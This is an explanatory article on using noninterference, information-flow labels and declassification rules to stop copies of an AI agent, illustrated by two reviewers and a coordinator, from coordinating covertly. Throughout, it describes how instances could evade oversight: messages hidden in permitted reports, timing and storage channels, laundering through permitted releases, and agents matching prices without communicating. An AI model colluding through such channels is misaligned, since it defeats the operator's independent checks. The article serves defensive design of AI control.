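# Can noninterference guarantees stop separate AI agent instances from coordinating covertly?

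## The problem of keeping copies of an agent apart

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Companies often run many copies of one agent at once. Each running copy, called an *instance*, has its own tools and its own context (the text it is working from), but several instances may share the same model weights, the numbers set by training. Operators sometimes need instances to work independently, for example when one checks another's work. They want to prevent *covert coordination*, in which instances act jointly in a way that their operator did not intend and cannot see.

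For more than fifty years, computer security researchers have developed theory about how to stop programs from passing information to one another. The central property in this theory is *noninterference*, which means that one party's actions do not affect what another party observes. How much the theory helps with copies of an agent depends on what the copies already share.

The boundary between instances is partly a matter of convention. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, tie an instance to a context window and the user who opened it, roughly one chat session, so regenerating a reply creates a new instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) also includes the instance's state, memory and interaction history in its definition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone copying an agent can copy just the weights, the weights and the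 system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far. The more they copy, the more the two instances have in common before either does anything.

Chan and colleagues describe different instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect a shared entity, such as the same user's bank account. These exceptions cover many cases. Even causally independent instances can make correlated mistakes, because they run on the same weights.

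### Two reviewers and a coordinator

Suppose a company has two copies of one model, reviewer A and reviewer B, review every proposed change to its software. Each gets the same change, in its own context and its own sandbox (a walled-off computing environment), and returns a verdict, approve or reject, with a written report. A coordinator, an ordinary program and not a model, collects the verdicts and accepts the change only if both reviewers approve. If they disagree, the coordinator shows each reviewer the other's report and asks again.

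Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system already in use, which sends a team of agents to each proposed change. The agents look for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank it by severity. A human still approves the change in that system, whereas the example has no human approval and so relies heavily on the two verdicts being separate.

A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses a given serious flaw 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss it 10% of the time and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer has a miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation ρ, the standard formula for the chance that both miss the flaw is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so a correlation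 of 0.5 gives 5.5%. This calculation assumes honest mistakes. If the reviewers wanted to let one particular change through and could agree on which one, their average miss rate would not predict whether they would approve it.

Separation also limits what a group of agents can do together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* analyses an incident in which agents used exploits that other agents had posted to a shared message board.

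In practice, instances in separate sandboxes still share a good deal of infrastructure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own virtual machine and no internet access, but every agent's requests went through one gateway to a shared code repository and a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic's engineers intended this sharing because the agents had to build on one another's results.

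### Three routes to acting together

The obvious way for reviewers A and B to coordinate is to hide a message on a *permitted channel*, a route that the operator allows. For example, the coordinator may forward A's report to B without noticing that it carries a second meaning. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking content is called *steganography*.

A *covert channel* carries information without a report, by a route that nobody meant for communication. If both reviewers run their tests on the same server, A's tests may slow B's down, and B could in principle learn something from the delay. Such effects can be strong. Anthropic's engineers first ran the Fermat team's agents on a single shared machine, before giving each agent its own, and Martin reports that more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. Nothing suggests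 that those agents were signalling, but when one instance's memory use affects whether another can run at all, a covert channel is possible.

Agents can also match one another's behaviour without exchanging any messages. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another, agents playing competing sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny after every direct communication channel was removed. The pricing result is more alarming, but it is harder to interpret because the sellers shared a resource, a public listings board that they could all read. The branch names are better evidence for coordination without messages, because nobody would deliberately arrange a naming collision that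 only gets in the way.

Noninterference applies to hidden messages and covert channels, but not to matching behaviour. Two reviewers that never exchange any information satisfy it, yet they may still approve the same bad change.

### Lampson's bill

The security literature on this problem goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a *customer* who runs somebody else's program, the *service*, on private data. The service is of no use without the data, but the customer wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the service's *owner*. Lampson pointed out that the customer can see from wrong outputs that a service is doing its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

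Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The service can store the data and return it when the owner next calls. It can write a file to the owner's directory, or create a temporary file whose existence the owner can check. It can send the owner's program a message. The system uses locks to stop one program from writing a file while another reads it, so the service can open and close files to make the locks work as a shared yes-or-no variable. It can also vary its load on the machine while the owner watches the system speed up and slow down.

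The service can also leak customer data through the bill. The owner must get a copy, and the exact amount can encode data even though the bill is permitted and the customer sees all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the customer would accept any amount from $10.00 to $20.23. The choice among these 1,024 (2¹⁰) amounts can carry 10 bits. A channel with *N* acceptable values that the receiver can tell apart carries at most log₂ *N* bits per use, and this maximum is its *capacity*. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

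Lampson proposed two remedies. The first, which he called masking, removes the channel by letting the customer determine what goes into it. For billing, the owner publishes a price list, the customer works out the bill, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, much as with an industrial purchase order. (If the service sees the data before it decides, a refusal can reveal one bit.) For a channel like system load, the operating system would have to force the program's behaviour to fit the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic, which can take a lot of resources. The second remedy takes fewer resources. It leaves the channel open but reduces its capacity, if the customer can accept some leakage. Lampson also considered total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, but he dismissed it as impractical because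 even routine input and output involve calls on the operating system.

Reviewer A corresponds to the service, reviewer B to the owner, the coordinator to the customer, and A's report to the bill. Masking mostly fails here, because a coordinator that could work out A's report for itself would not need A. Reducing capacity is still possible. The coordinator can discard the reports and pass on only the verdicts, which cuts the channel from pages of prose to one bit per review but loses the reasons. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, also applies the example of the bill to AI agents, and warns that one bit may be enough for serious harm if the sender can choose which fact it conveys.

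Lampson assumed that a confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next. A reviewer meets that condition if it starts every review with an empty context, but not if it has a notes file.

These terms have changed meaning since 1973. Lampson divided his examples into storage channels, legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, and used "covert" only for things like system load. In Kemmerer's later scheme, as described by Crowell, Ng and colleagues, a channel is overt if it uses objects meant for holding data, such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses anything else, such as file locks or a device's busy flag. Covert channels in this newer sense include both *storage channels*, where one party changes some state of the system and another checks it, and *timing channels*. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines a timing channel as one that transmits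 information by when something happens rather than what happens. For the two reviewers, a lock on a shared test file would be a storage channel, and the length of A's test run would be a timing channel.

Blocking such channels requires finding them first, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His argument that confinement is feasible assumed that his examples covered the full range.

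### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described a related case, in which two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape. The warden will let them exchange letters if he can read everything in them. They accept, so they have to plan the escape in letters that look harmless. This is why people call a channel's inspector "the warden".

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the idea came out of work on verifying a nuclear test ban. The channel's host needs to check that each message contains only the agreed information, while the receiver needs to know that nobody has forged it. In Simmons's simplest example, every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds exactly the expected message and concludes that nothing is hidden in it. The decrypted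 text does hide nothing, but the receiver learns one extra bit from which form the sender picked. Simmons showed that detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher, and that in some digital signature schemes the hidden channel could carry as much as the open one.

A warden can read every word and still miss a message hidden in the choice between equally acceptable versions of a text. A choice between two versions can carry one bit, and a code review in English can carry many more because it has an enormous number of acceptable wordings. A coordinator that scans reports for anything odd can miss messages in the same way.

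### Labels instead of inspection

Another approach, *information-flow control*, tracks where a message came from and ignores what it seems to mean. Each piece of data carries a *label* that specifies who may read it or how far to trust its source, and the system enforces rules on where labelled data, and anything derived from it, may go.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) defines how labels combine. When a program combines data labelled *X* with data labelled *Y*, the result is labelled *X* ⊕ *Y*, the lowest label that both *X* and *Y* may flow into. This label is their least upper bound. The program may store the result in a place labelled *Z* only if *X* ⊕ *Y* may flow to *Z*. A set of labels is a *lattice* if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

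The smallest useful lattice has two levels. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives one for confidentiality, Public ≤ Secret, and one for integrity, Trusted ≤ Untrusted. Trusted is the lower level because "≤" means "may flow to", and trusted data may go anywhere, while untrusted data must not reach a trusted component.

Two reviewers need four labels: the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The software change carries the empty label, so both reviewers may read it. Everything that A writes carries {A}, so B cannot read it, because B may read only data labelled {B} or the empty set. The coordinator reads both reports, so its combined verdict carries {A, B} and cannot go back to either reviewer. These restrictions keep the reviewers apart, but they also rule out the second round, in which each reviewer reads the other's report and the pair may catch its subtler bugs. An operator who wants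 to keep that round has to make a deliberate exception to the rule, called a *declassification*.

Labels also have to account for information that passes without being copied. Denning distinguished *explicit flow*, in which a program copies or computes one value from another, from *implicit flow*, in which a secret value changes what the program does. In her example, if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0. Suppose *b* starts at 1. Anyone who later finds *b* still at 1 knows that *a* was not 0, although the program never assigned a value to *b*. The coordinator can leak information in the same way. If it asks B for a second opinion only when A has objected, B can infer the objection from the request without seeing any of A's report.

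### What a proof covers

Denning explicitly left covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load, out of her model. Every formal guarantee has a similar limit, because it is a theorem about a mathematical model of the system and holds only for what that model includes.

Within the model, a proof gives more assurance than any amount of testing because it covers every possible execution, while tests cover only some, as Jaeger and Hardin (2009) point out in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*. They also show that a proof is worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Their paper includes two self-contradictory specifications that most tools for one well-known method would report as "100% proven". Even with sound assumptions, an attacker may break a security property of the real system while every property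 of the model still holds, as *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out about security reasoning in general.

Time is one of the things a proof can easily leave out. The methods that Jaeger and Hardin discuss compare a program with its specification only by inputs and outputs, so any two correct sorting algorithms count as the same however long they take. A proof of that sort could hold for the reviewers' shared test server even though A's tests still slowed B's down. Researchers can add some of this back to the model. Barthe describes models in which an observer sees the condition tested at every branch and the address of every memory access, so a proof over such a model also rules out leaks through branches and memory addresses.

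For the two reviewers, someone must list everything B can observe, including the text it receives, when the text arrives, which files exist, and how busy the server is. A theorem that A has no effect on B covers only the items on that list.

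## What the noninterference theorems prove

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the standard definition of noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a computer system as a machine that several users share. The machine starts in a fixed state, users issue commands that may change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. A user can be a person or a program, so reviewers A and B both count.

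Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any of the users. To *purge* A from *w*, delete every command that A issued and leave the rest in order. Then A is noninterfering with B if, for every possible *w*:

output to B after *w* = output to B after purge(*w*, A)

For example, suppose A runs the tests, B opens a file, A saves some notes and B lists a directory. Purging A's commands leaves only B's two, and noninterference requires B's directory listing to be the same with or without A's commands. If A's notes show up in the listing, A interferes with B.

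The equation covers only one direction. That suits a military system, where a user with secret clearance may read public files but must not affect what the public sees. Two reviewers who should work independently need a second equation with A and B swapped. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users *isolated* if the group and the users outside it do not interfere with each other. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) expressed the same aim differently. He wrote that what each user perceives should be indistinguishable from what an unshared machine could provide, which means reviewer B could not tell whether reviewer A was running.

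Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything the machine shows a user. They leave out what users learn by other routes and what users can infer from information the policy lets them have.

### Checking one command at a time

The definition covers every possible sequence of commands, and there are infinitely many. Ryan points out in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that someone who could only observe the machine from outside would have to test it exhaustively, which is impossible. A technique called *unwinding* avoids this problem by replacing the statement about whole sequences with conditions on single commands.

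Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a clean version. The person doing the proof first decides which states of the machine "look alike" to B. This has to be an equivalence relation, so if state 1 looks like state 2 and state 2 looks like state 3, then state 1 looks like state 3. The proof then needs three conditions:

- **Output consistency:** if two states look alike to B, any command from B returns the same output in both.
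- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike to B, they still look alike to B after the same command runs in both.
- **Local respect:** a command from A leaves the machine in a state that looks, to B, like the state before it.

If all three conditions hold, A is noninterfering with B. The proof compares two runs from the same starting state, one of the full command sequence and one of the purged sequence. Both runs execute B's commands, and step consistency keeps their states looking alike to B. Only the full run executes A's commands, but local respect ensures that the states still look alike to B after each one. Because the final states look alike to B, output consistency guarantees that B's next command returns the same output in both runs.

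Noninterference fails in a toy machine where the coordinator gives each request from reviewers A and B a ticket number from one shared counter. The state is a single number *n*, which starts at 0, and each request raises *n* by one and returns the new value. If A makes two requests and then B makes one, B gets ticket 3. If A's requests are purged, B gets ticket 1. So A interferes with B, and by the same argument B interferes with A. If A can make anywhere from 0 to 1,023 requests between two of B's, the gap between B's ticket numbers can carry 10 bits.

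No choice of relation satisfies all three conditions. B's next ticket is *n* + 1, so output consistency lets two states look alike to B only if they have the same *n*. But A's request changes *n* to *n* + 1, and local respect requires the states before and after that request to look alike to B, so local respect fails. Declaring that all states look alike to B would satisfy local respect but violate output consistency, because B gets different tickets in states that supposedly look the same.

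Giving each reviewer its own counter fixes the leak. The state is now a pair (*a*, *b*), and two states look alike to B if they have the same *b*. B's next ticket depends only on *b*, so output consistency holds. A's requests change only *a*, so local respect holds. Any given command either raises *b* by one in both states or leaves it unchanged in both, so step consistency holds. The same argument works for A. The coordinator can put a letter in front of each number to keep tickets unique (A-3, B-3). Ticket numbers no longer show the reviewers who asked first, which was the information that leaked. If the coordinator needs the order, it can keep a third count that neither reviewer sees.

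Step consistency rules out delayed leaks. If the repaired machine also had a command, "renumber", that B could use to set its own counter equal to A's, A's requests would still change nothing that B could see at the time, so local respect would hold. But B could later renumber to find out how many requests A had made. The states (0, 0) and (5, 0) look alike to B, but renumbering turns them into (0, 0) and (5, 5), which B can tell apart, so step consistency fails.

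Shared counters, such as build numbers and process IDs, are common in real systems, and many other shared objects behave similarly. In Ryan's example, a user tries to create a file and gets an error because a file of that name already exists in a more secret area. The error reveals that the secret file exists. As with the separate counters, the standard fix is to let each security level have its own file of that name.

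Rushby also proved that unwinding is complete, meaning that every secure machine has a relation that satisfies the three conditions. So if no relation works, as with the shared counter, the machine is insecure.

For systems that store data in named locations, Rushby derived a more practical check. It uses a list of every location, who can change it and who can read it. To enforce the list, the system must ensure that a command's output and any new values it writes depend only on locations its user can read, and that the command changes only locations its user is allowed to change. A and B are then isolated if neither can change a location the other can read, a condition the shared counter fails.

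### Proofs about a model that nobody understands

The proof is about the sandbox, the counters, the file system and the coordinator, which are ordinary programs around the language model. The definition treats the model only as a source of commands, so the proof doesn't depend on knowing why the model acts as it does, which is still poorly understood.

Because *w* can be any sequence, the proof covers any commands the model might issue, whether it is honest, mistaken or trying hard to communicate with the other reviewer. The proof doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals, and the guarantee still holds if the model's weights change, as long as the machine stays the same. Ryan describes the definition's assumptions as a deliberate worst case, in which hostile users know the system's design completely and pool everything they have.

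A language model usually picks each word by sampling, so a reviewer may issue different commands each time it runs. This randomness doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because each run produces some sequence *w*, and the equation holds for every *w*.

The proof does not constrain the state in which the machine and its users start. Purging removes A's commands during the run, but it leaves in place any notes file that existed beforehand and anything A and B share because they have the same weights, so their choices may still match.

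The original definition leaves out time, which in effect assumes that no user can tell when anything happens. Ryan calls this "wholly unrealistic, but we have to start somewhere". In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014) study machines whose users can all see a common clock. Users of these machines can observe delays, so it is a violation if A's tests slow down B's. They show that an algorithm can always decide whether a finite machine meets each of several definitions of security, including one based on unwinding.

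Noninterference can also be too strict, because it rules out any effect of secret inputs on what an observer sees, even an effect that carries no usable information. Ryan gives the example of encryption. Changing a secret message changes the encrypted text sent over an open network, so the sender interferes with anyone watching, even if the cipher is strong enough that the watcher learns nothing about the content.

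### Why no single run can settle it

An operator can check some security rules by reading logs instead of proving that the system obeys them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Each run on its own either obeys or breaks the rule, so a monitor that watches one run at a time can enforce it. They call such a rule a *trace property*, where a trace is the record of one run.

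Noninterference is what Clarkson and Schneider call a *hyperproperty*, which picks out a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs. It is not a trace property, which picks out a set of acceptable runs, because it depends on how runs compare with each other. Suppose A makes two requests and B then gets ticket 3. If they share a counter, this run is part of a leak. If they have separate counters and B's happens to start at 2, the run is harmless, because B would have got ticket 3 whatever A did. The logs are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened in a different run, where A did something else.

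Two runs can be enough to expose a leak. If the machine is deterministic, the operator can record a run, replay it without A's commands and compare what B sees. Any difference proves interference. Clarkson and Schneider call a property *2-safety* if a violation always shows up in some pair of finite runs, and they show that such a property reduces to an ordinary trace property of a bigger system. That system is two copies of the original running side by side, and standard proof tools can then be used to prove that B always sees the same thing in both.

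The replay test is easy to run, and an operator of two reviewers could well use it, but it can't replace a proof. It checks only the sequences that someone thought to try or that happened to occur. A test that stops at A's 499th request will miss a leak that starts after the 500th. If the reviewers are trying to avoid detection, the sequences in the logs are also ones they chose.

### When the machine itself is random

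Replaying a run assumes that the machine behaves the same way each time. If part of the machine is random, B may see different outputs even when A does the same thing, and the purge equation then fails for reasons unrelated to A. This can happen with AI agents if the model's sampling counts as part of the machine, for example because both reviewers get their text from one server. Schedulers and networks are also unpredictable.

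One response is to ask only what is *possible*. Clarkson and Schneider's formulation of *generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs, there is a third in which A's inputs match the first run and everything B does and sees matches the second. So whatever B sees, it can't rule out anything that A might have entered.

That is weak protection. Suppose a machine takes one bit from A and shows it to B, correctly 99% of the time and flipped otherwise. Both outputs are possible whatever A enters, so B can't rule out either input. The machine therefore passes, even though B can almost always tell which bit A entered. The standard formula for a channel with random errors gives a capacity of about 0.92 bits per use, compared with 1 bit for an error-free channel.

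The stronger requirement, *probabilistic noninterference*, is that A's actions must not change the probability of anything B might see. The 99% machine fails because changing A's bit can raise the probability that B sees a 1 from 1% to 99%. Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic systems and gave two definitions of information-flow security for it. Operators of AI agents need a requirement like this whenever sampling happens inside the shared machine.

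Whether the two reviewers can safely share a random number generator depends on how it produces its numbers. If each draw is truly random and independent, A's draws don't affect the probabilities of B's, so sharing is safe. But software generators are usually deterministic programs that step through a fixed list of numbers from a starting seed. Each draw by A then moves B one place further down the list, so A's draws affect what B sees, as with the ticket counter. B may find this hard to exploit without knowing the seed, but a proof that assumed true randomness would not cover it.

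Another weakness of definitions based on possibility is that a specification can satisfy them and still permit implementations that leak secrets. This matters because engineers normally start from a loose specification and then choose among the behaviours it permits. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It passes because its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but the specification also permits an implementation that always outputs the secret. Similarly, someone might prove that a scheduler is safe on the assumption that it may serve requests in any order, and an engineer might then install one that serves B last whenever A is busy.

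Testing also cannot show that a system violates such a definition, because the definition requires certain runs to exist, and a run that has not turned up yet might turn up later. Clarkson and Schneider prove that no finite set of finite runs can show a violation of this type of security property. They also describe a stricter alternative, *observational determinism*, which requires the system to look deterministic to B. A pair of runs can show that a system violates it, and it still holds when engineers make the specification more precise. For two reviewers, it seems the better target wherever the operator can make the shared parts deterministic.

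### Users who react to what they see

Some definitions fail because they treat A's commands as a list fixed in advance. The alternative is to treat each user as following a *strategy*, a rule that picks the user's next action from everything the user has seen so far. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, trace this approach to a 1990 paper by Wittbold and Johnson.

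An abstract machine illustrates the difference. In each round, it tosses a fair coin and shows A the result as a 0 or a 1. A then enters a bit, and the machine shows B a 0 if that bit matches the coin and a 1 if it doesn't. If A's bits come from a list written before the coin tosses, B sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability in every round, whatever is on the list, and so learns nothing about it. The machine satisfies *nondeducibility*, which requires B's observations to be consistent with every possible list of inputs from A. It also satisfies the probabilistic requirement, as long as A follows a list written in advance.

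But A sees the coin before entering its bit. It matches the coin to send a 0 and enters the opposite bit to send a 1. B then receives A's message without errors at one bit per round, which is the most the machine could leak. The same machine leaks nothing if A's inputs are a list fixed in advance.

Language-model agents react constantly, because each action depends on the whole context, including the results of earlier actions. So a definition that holds only for fixed lists is close to useless for them. The stronger definition requires that B's observations reveal nothing about which strategy A follows. For the finite clocked machines of Cassez and colleagues, an algorithm can again check this kind of definition.

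Clark and Hunt show that deterministic programs do not need a separate definition of noninterference for users who follow strategies, choosing each command based on what they have seen so far. Once A and B have each settled on a strategy, a deterministic machine allows only one sequence of commands, and the original definition already covers every sequence. This is a good reason to remove randomness from whatever the instances share, because a simple proof then also covers these more dangerous users.

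Nondeducibility has defenders for some purposes. McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that it is a theory of information sharing, and he develops a separate theory of flow in which causes matter. The difference between sharing and flow is smaller for two reviewers than for a military system, because the operator wants to stop information moving in either direction. Nondeducibility still has the problem with strategies, however.

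### Joining secure parts

An agent system can be insecure even if each of its parts is secure, when those parts are nondeterministic. This matters because nobody verifies a whole agent system at once, so an operator would want to prove the sandbox, the message queue and the coordinator secure separately. Ryan recounts that Daryl McCullough, who extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems, found that two systems can each satisfy his generalized version while their combination does not.

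A counting example along the lines of McCullough's shows how. Suppose that two components, Left and Right, both handle confidential messages from A. Each also sends out a random number of dummy messages. When a stop signal arrives, each component tells B whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received, including dummies, is odd or even. Either component is safe on its own, because the random dummies make odd and even equally likely whatever A does, so B learns nothing.

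When the two are connected, Left's dummies go to Right and Right's go to Left, and both stop counting at the same moment, so every dummy appears once in each count. If *D* dummies have passed between them and A has sent *k* messages to Left and none to Right, Left's count is *D* + *k* and Right's is *D*. B compares the two answers, and if they differ, *k* is odd. The randomness that protected each component cancels out, so A can send B one bit.

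This works only if messages run in both directions. If Left sends to Right but Right's dummies go somewhere else, the dummies still scramble Right's count but don't affect Left's, so B learns nothing from the comparison. This fits a general result in Zakinthinos and Lee (1995). *The composability of non-interference* proves McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition as long as there is no feedback. It also gives a method of composition that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. Agent systems have a lot of feedback, because a coordinator typically reads a result, sends a follow-up request and reads again.

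Other researchers changed the property so that it would still hold when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes *restrictiveness*, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. If every part of a system is restrictive, so is the whole. Another such property is *separability*, under which any behaviour on A's side can occur together with any behaviour on B's side. It is also preserved when systems are combined, and it suits two reviewers who should not affect each other at all. However, it forbids useful interaction as well as harmful interaction.

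Practical tools such as Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner enforce a property that tolerates leaks through whether a program makes progress or gets stuck. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two programs can each have this property and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel under a fair scheduler (one that keeps giving each program its turn). An operator who runs such a tool on each component separately can't assume that the whole system is secure.

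### Sending everything through a coordinator

When the reviewers disagree, the coordinator passes their reports between them, so their isolation is not meant to be permanent. The operator wants A to be able to affect the coordinator and the coordinator to be able to affect B, but A must not affect B directly. Such a policy is *intransitive* because permitting those two flows does not permit a direct flow from A to B.

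Plain noninterference can't express this, as Rushby explains in the 1992 report. If A must not interfere with B, then B must see the same thing when all of A's commands are deleted. But if A never submits a report, the coordinator has nothing to forward, and B sees the difference. Any coordinator that forwards A's reports therefore violates the policy. Satisfying it requires splitting the coordinator into two halves that never communicate, one that receives from A and one that sends to B, so A's reports would never reach B.

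The proof covers the coordinator's behaviour only if the coordinator's program is part of the machine. If the coordinator is instead a user that reads A's report and then types a message to B, purging A deletes the report but leaves the message in the sequence, as though the coordinator would have sent it anyway. The original equation can then hold even though the coordinator relays everything. Including the coordinator in the machine would be much harder if it were itself a language model.

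Rushby adopts a solution from earlier work by Haigh and Young, which changes the purge so that it deletes a command by A only if no later chain of permitted flows could have carried its effect to B. Suppose A submits a report, the coordinator forwards it, A edits its private notes, and B then looks at its inbox. The original purge deletes both of A's commands. The new purge keeps the report because the coordinator acted after it, but deletes the edit because the coordinator did nothing afterwards. The machine is secure if B sees the same thing with and without the edit. Rushby proves that the new definition agrees with the old one for policies with no such intermediary.

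Unwinding also carries over, except that *weak step consistency* replaces step consistency. It requires that if two states look alike to both B and whoever issues a command, they still look alike to B after the command. So when the coordinator acts, any change in what B sees can depend only on what B and the coordinator could already see, and not, for example, on a file that only A can read. Output consistency and local respect are unchanged, so A's commands still have no immediate effect on B.

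Formalizing such policies correctly took a decade. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, as they recognized in their next paper, and argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also wrong. An earlier method, removing the permitted channels and proving that the remaining parts were isolated, had a subtle flaw too. Rushby therefore had a computer check the proof of the new theorem. Nondeterminism adds further difficulty. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang start from a later definition for deterministic machines and propose several ways to extend it to nondeterministic ones.

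Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive on one side, called red, and leave on the other, called black. Their contents go through an encryption unit, but their headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them to deliver the messages. Intransitive noninterference can guarantee that nothing gets from red to black except through the encryption unit or the bypass. It doesn't guarantee that the bypass passes on only genuine headers. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

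The coordinator plays the same role as the bypass. A proof can establish that A's report reaches B only through the coordinator, and not through a counter, file or lock. But once the coordinator forwards the report, every word may affect B, including any wording that carries a second meaning. To limit that, the operator needs declassification rules, which specify what the coordinator may release and when.

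## Rules for releasing information on purpose

The coordinator in the running example can't do its job without breaking noninterference, even if it forwards no reports. B knows its own verdict, so if it hears that the reviewers disagreed, it can work out A's. The coordinator could hide disagreements by asking for a second round every time, but if B approved a change and later finds it in the company's code, it can still tell that A approved it too.

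Many ordinary programs have to release some secret information. A login page that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else, and a payroll report that gives the average salary reveals something about every salary. Declassification rules limit such releases.

### What, who, where and when

*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) classifies proposed release rules by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The operator of the two reviewers needs a rule for each of these four aspects.

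A rule about *what* could be that B may learn whether A approved, and nothing else from A's report. Sabelfeld and Sands express such rules through the secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. If a program may reveal only whether a number is odd or even, it has to look the same to the observer when the number is 4 as when it is 10. Likewise, B has to see the same thing for any two reports in which A gives the same verdict. (FIDES, an information-flow control system for AI agents, bases a release rule on the type of an output, such as a yes or no, and other rules cap only the number of bits.)

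To control *who* releases information, the operator could require that only the coordinator's code can release a verdict, and that neither reviewer can request it. Some systems instead record an owner in each label and let the owner release the data. In such a system, the operator has to own whatever the reviewers write, because A could otherwise release its own report, and A may be the one trying to reach B.

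A rule about *where* information is released could allow A's verdict to reach B only through one function in the coordinator's code. Intransitive noninterference is a rule of this kind. A rule about *when* could prevent the coordinator from releasing anything until it has recorded both first-round verdicts, much as a vendor sends a software key only after confirming payment. A's verdict then can't affect B's first verdict through the coordinator, even if the two exchange information later.

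A rule that covers only one of these leaves room for *laundering*, in which an attacker uses a permitted release to obtain information it was not meant to cover. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the attacker chooses which digits, four purchases reveal a 16-digit number. Similarly, if the coordinator may quote one line of A's report per round and B picks the line, B can eventually collect the whole report. For this reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* for combining different kinds of rules.

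### Delimited release and the average salary

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give an exact definition of a rule about what a program releases. The programmer marks each expression that the program may reveal with the word "declassify". Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be the marked expressions in a program *c*, and let a memory be a list of the values of all its variables. With just two levels, public and secret, *c* satisfies *delimited release* if the following holds for any two starting memories *M*₁ and *M*₂:

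if *M*₁ and *M*₂ have the same public values, and every *e*ᵢ has the same value in *M*₁ as in *M*₂, then *c* ends with the same public values from both

The comparison applies only if both runs finish. Without the condition on *e*ᵢ, this would be ordinary noninterference. That condition exempts differences that change the value of a marked expression, because the programmer has agreed to reveal those.

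Take a company with two employees, whose secret salaries are *h*₁ and *h*₂. This program publishes the average:

avg := declassify((*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2)

Suppose the salaries are $40,000 and $60,000 in *M*₁ and the other way round in *M*₂. The average is $50,000 in both, and the program publishes $50,000 in both, as the definition requires. Now suppose that someone adds a line at the start:

*h*₂ := *h*₁
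avg := declassify((*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2)

This program publishes the first employee's exact salary, which is $40,000 in *M*₁ and $60,000 in *M*₂. The two memories still have the same public values and the same average at the start, so the different results violate delimited release. Checking only the release line would miss the problem, because that line is identical in both programs.

Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the property with a type system, a set of rules for checking code without running it. The main rule is that a program may not change a variable before releasing an expression that contains it. The rule is stricter than necessary. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (odd or even) and then releases the parity, which reveals less than the number itself.

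An attacker can also launder information by asking a permitted question repeatedly. In another of their examples, a shop may learn whether an electronic wallet holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker who chooses the prices can find any whole-dollar balance from $0 to $1,023 in ten questions. The attack program violates delimited release because it keeps changing the numbers that go into the comparison. The reviewers could do something similar if the coordinator reveals whether both flagged the same line of code, because B can flag a different line each round until it gets a match.

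Delimited release doesn't control how a value marked for release gets out. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that a program satisfies it even if the marked release never runs and the same value leaks somewhere else. If the coordinator's code marks A's verdict for release, the verdict could reach B through a ticket number instead of the marked release, and the program would still satisfy the definition.

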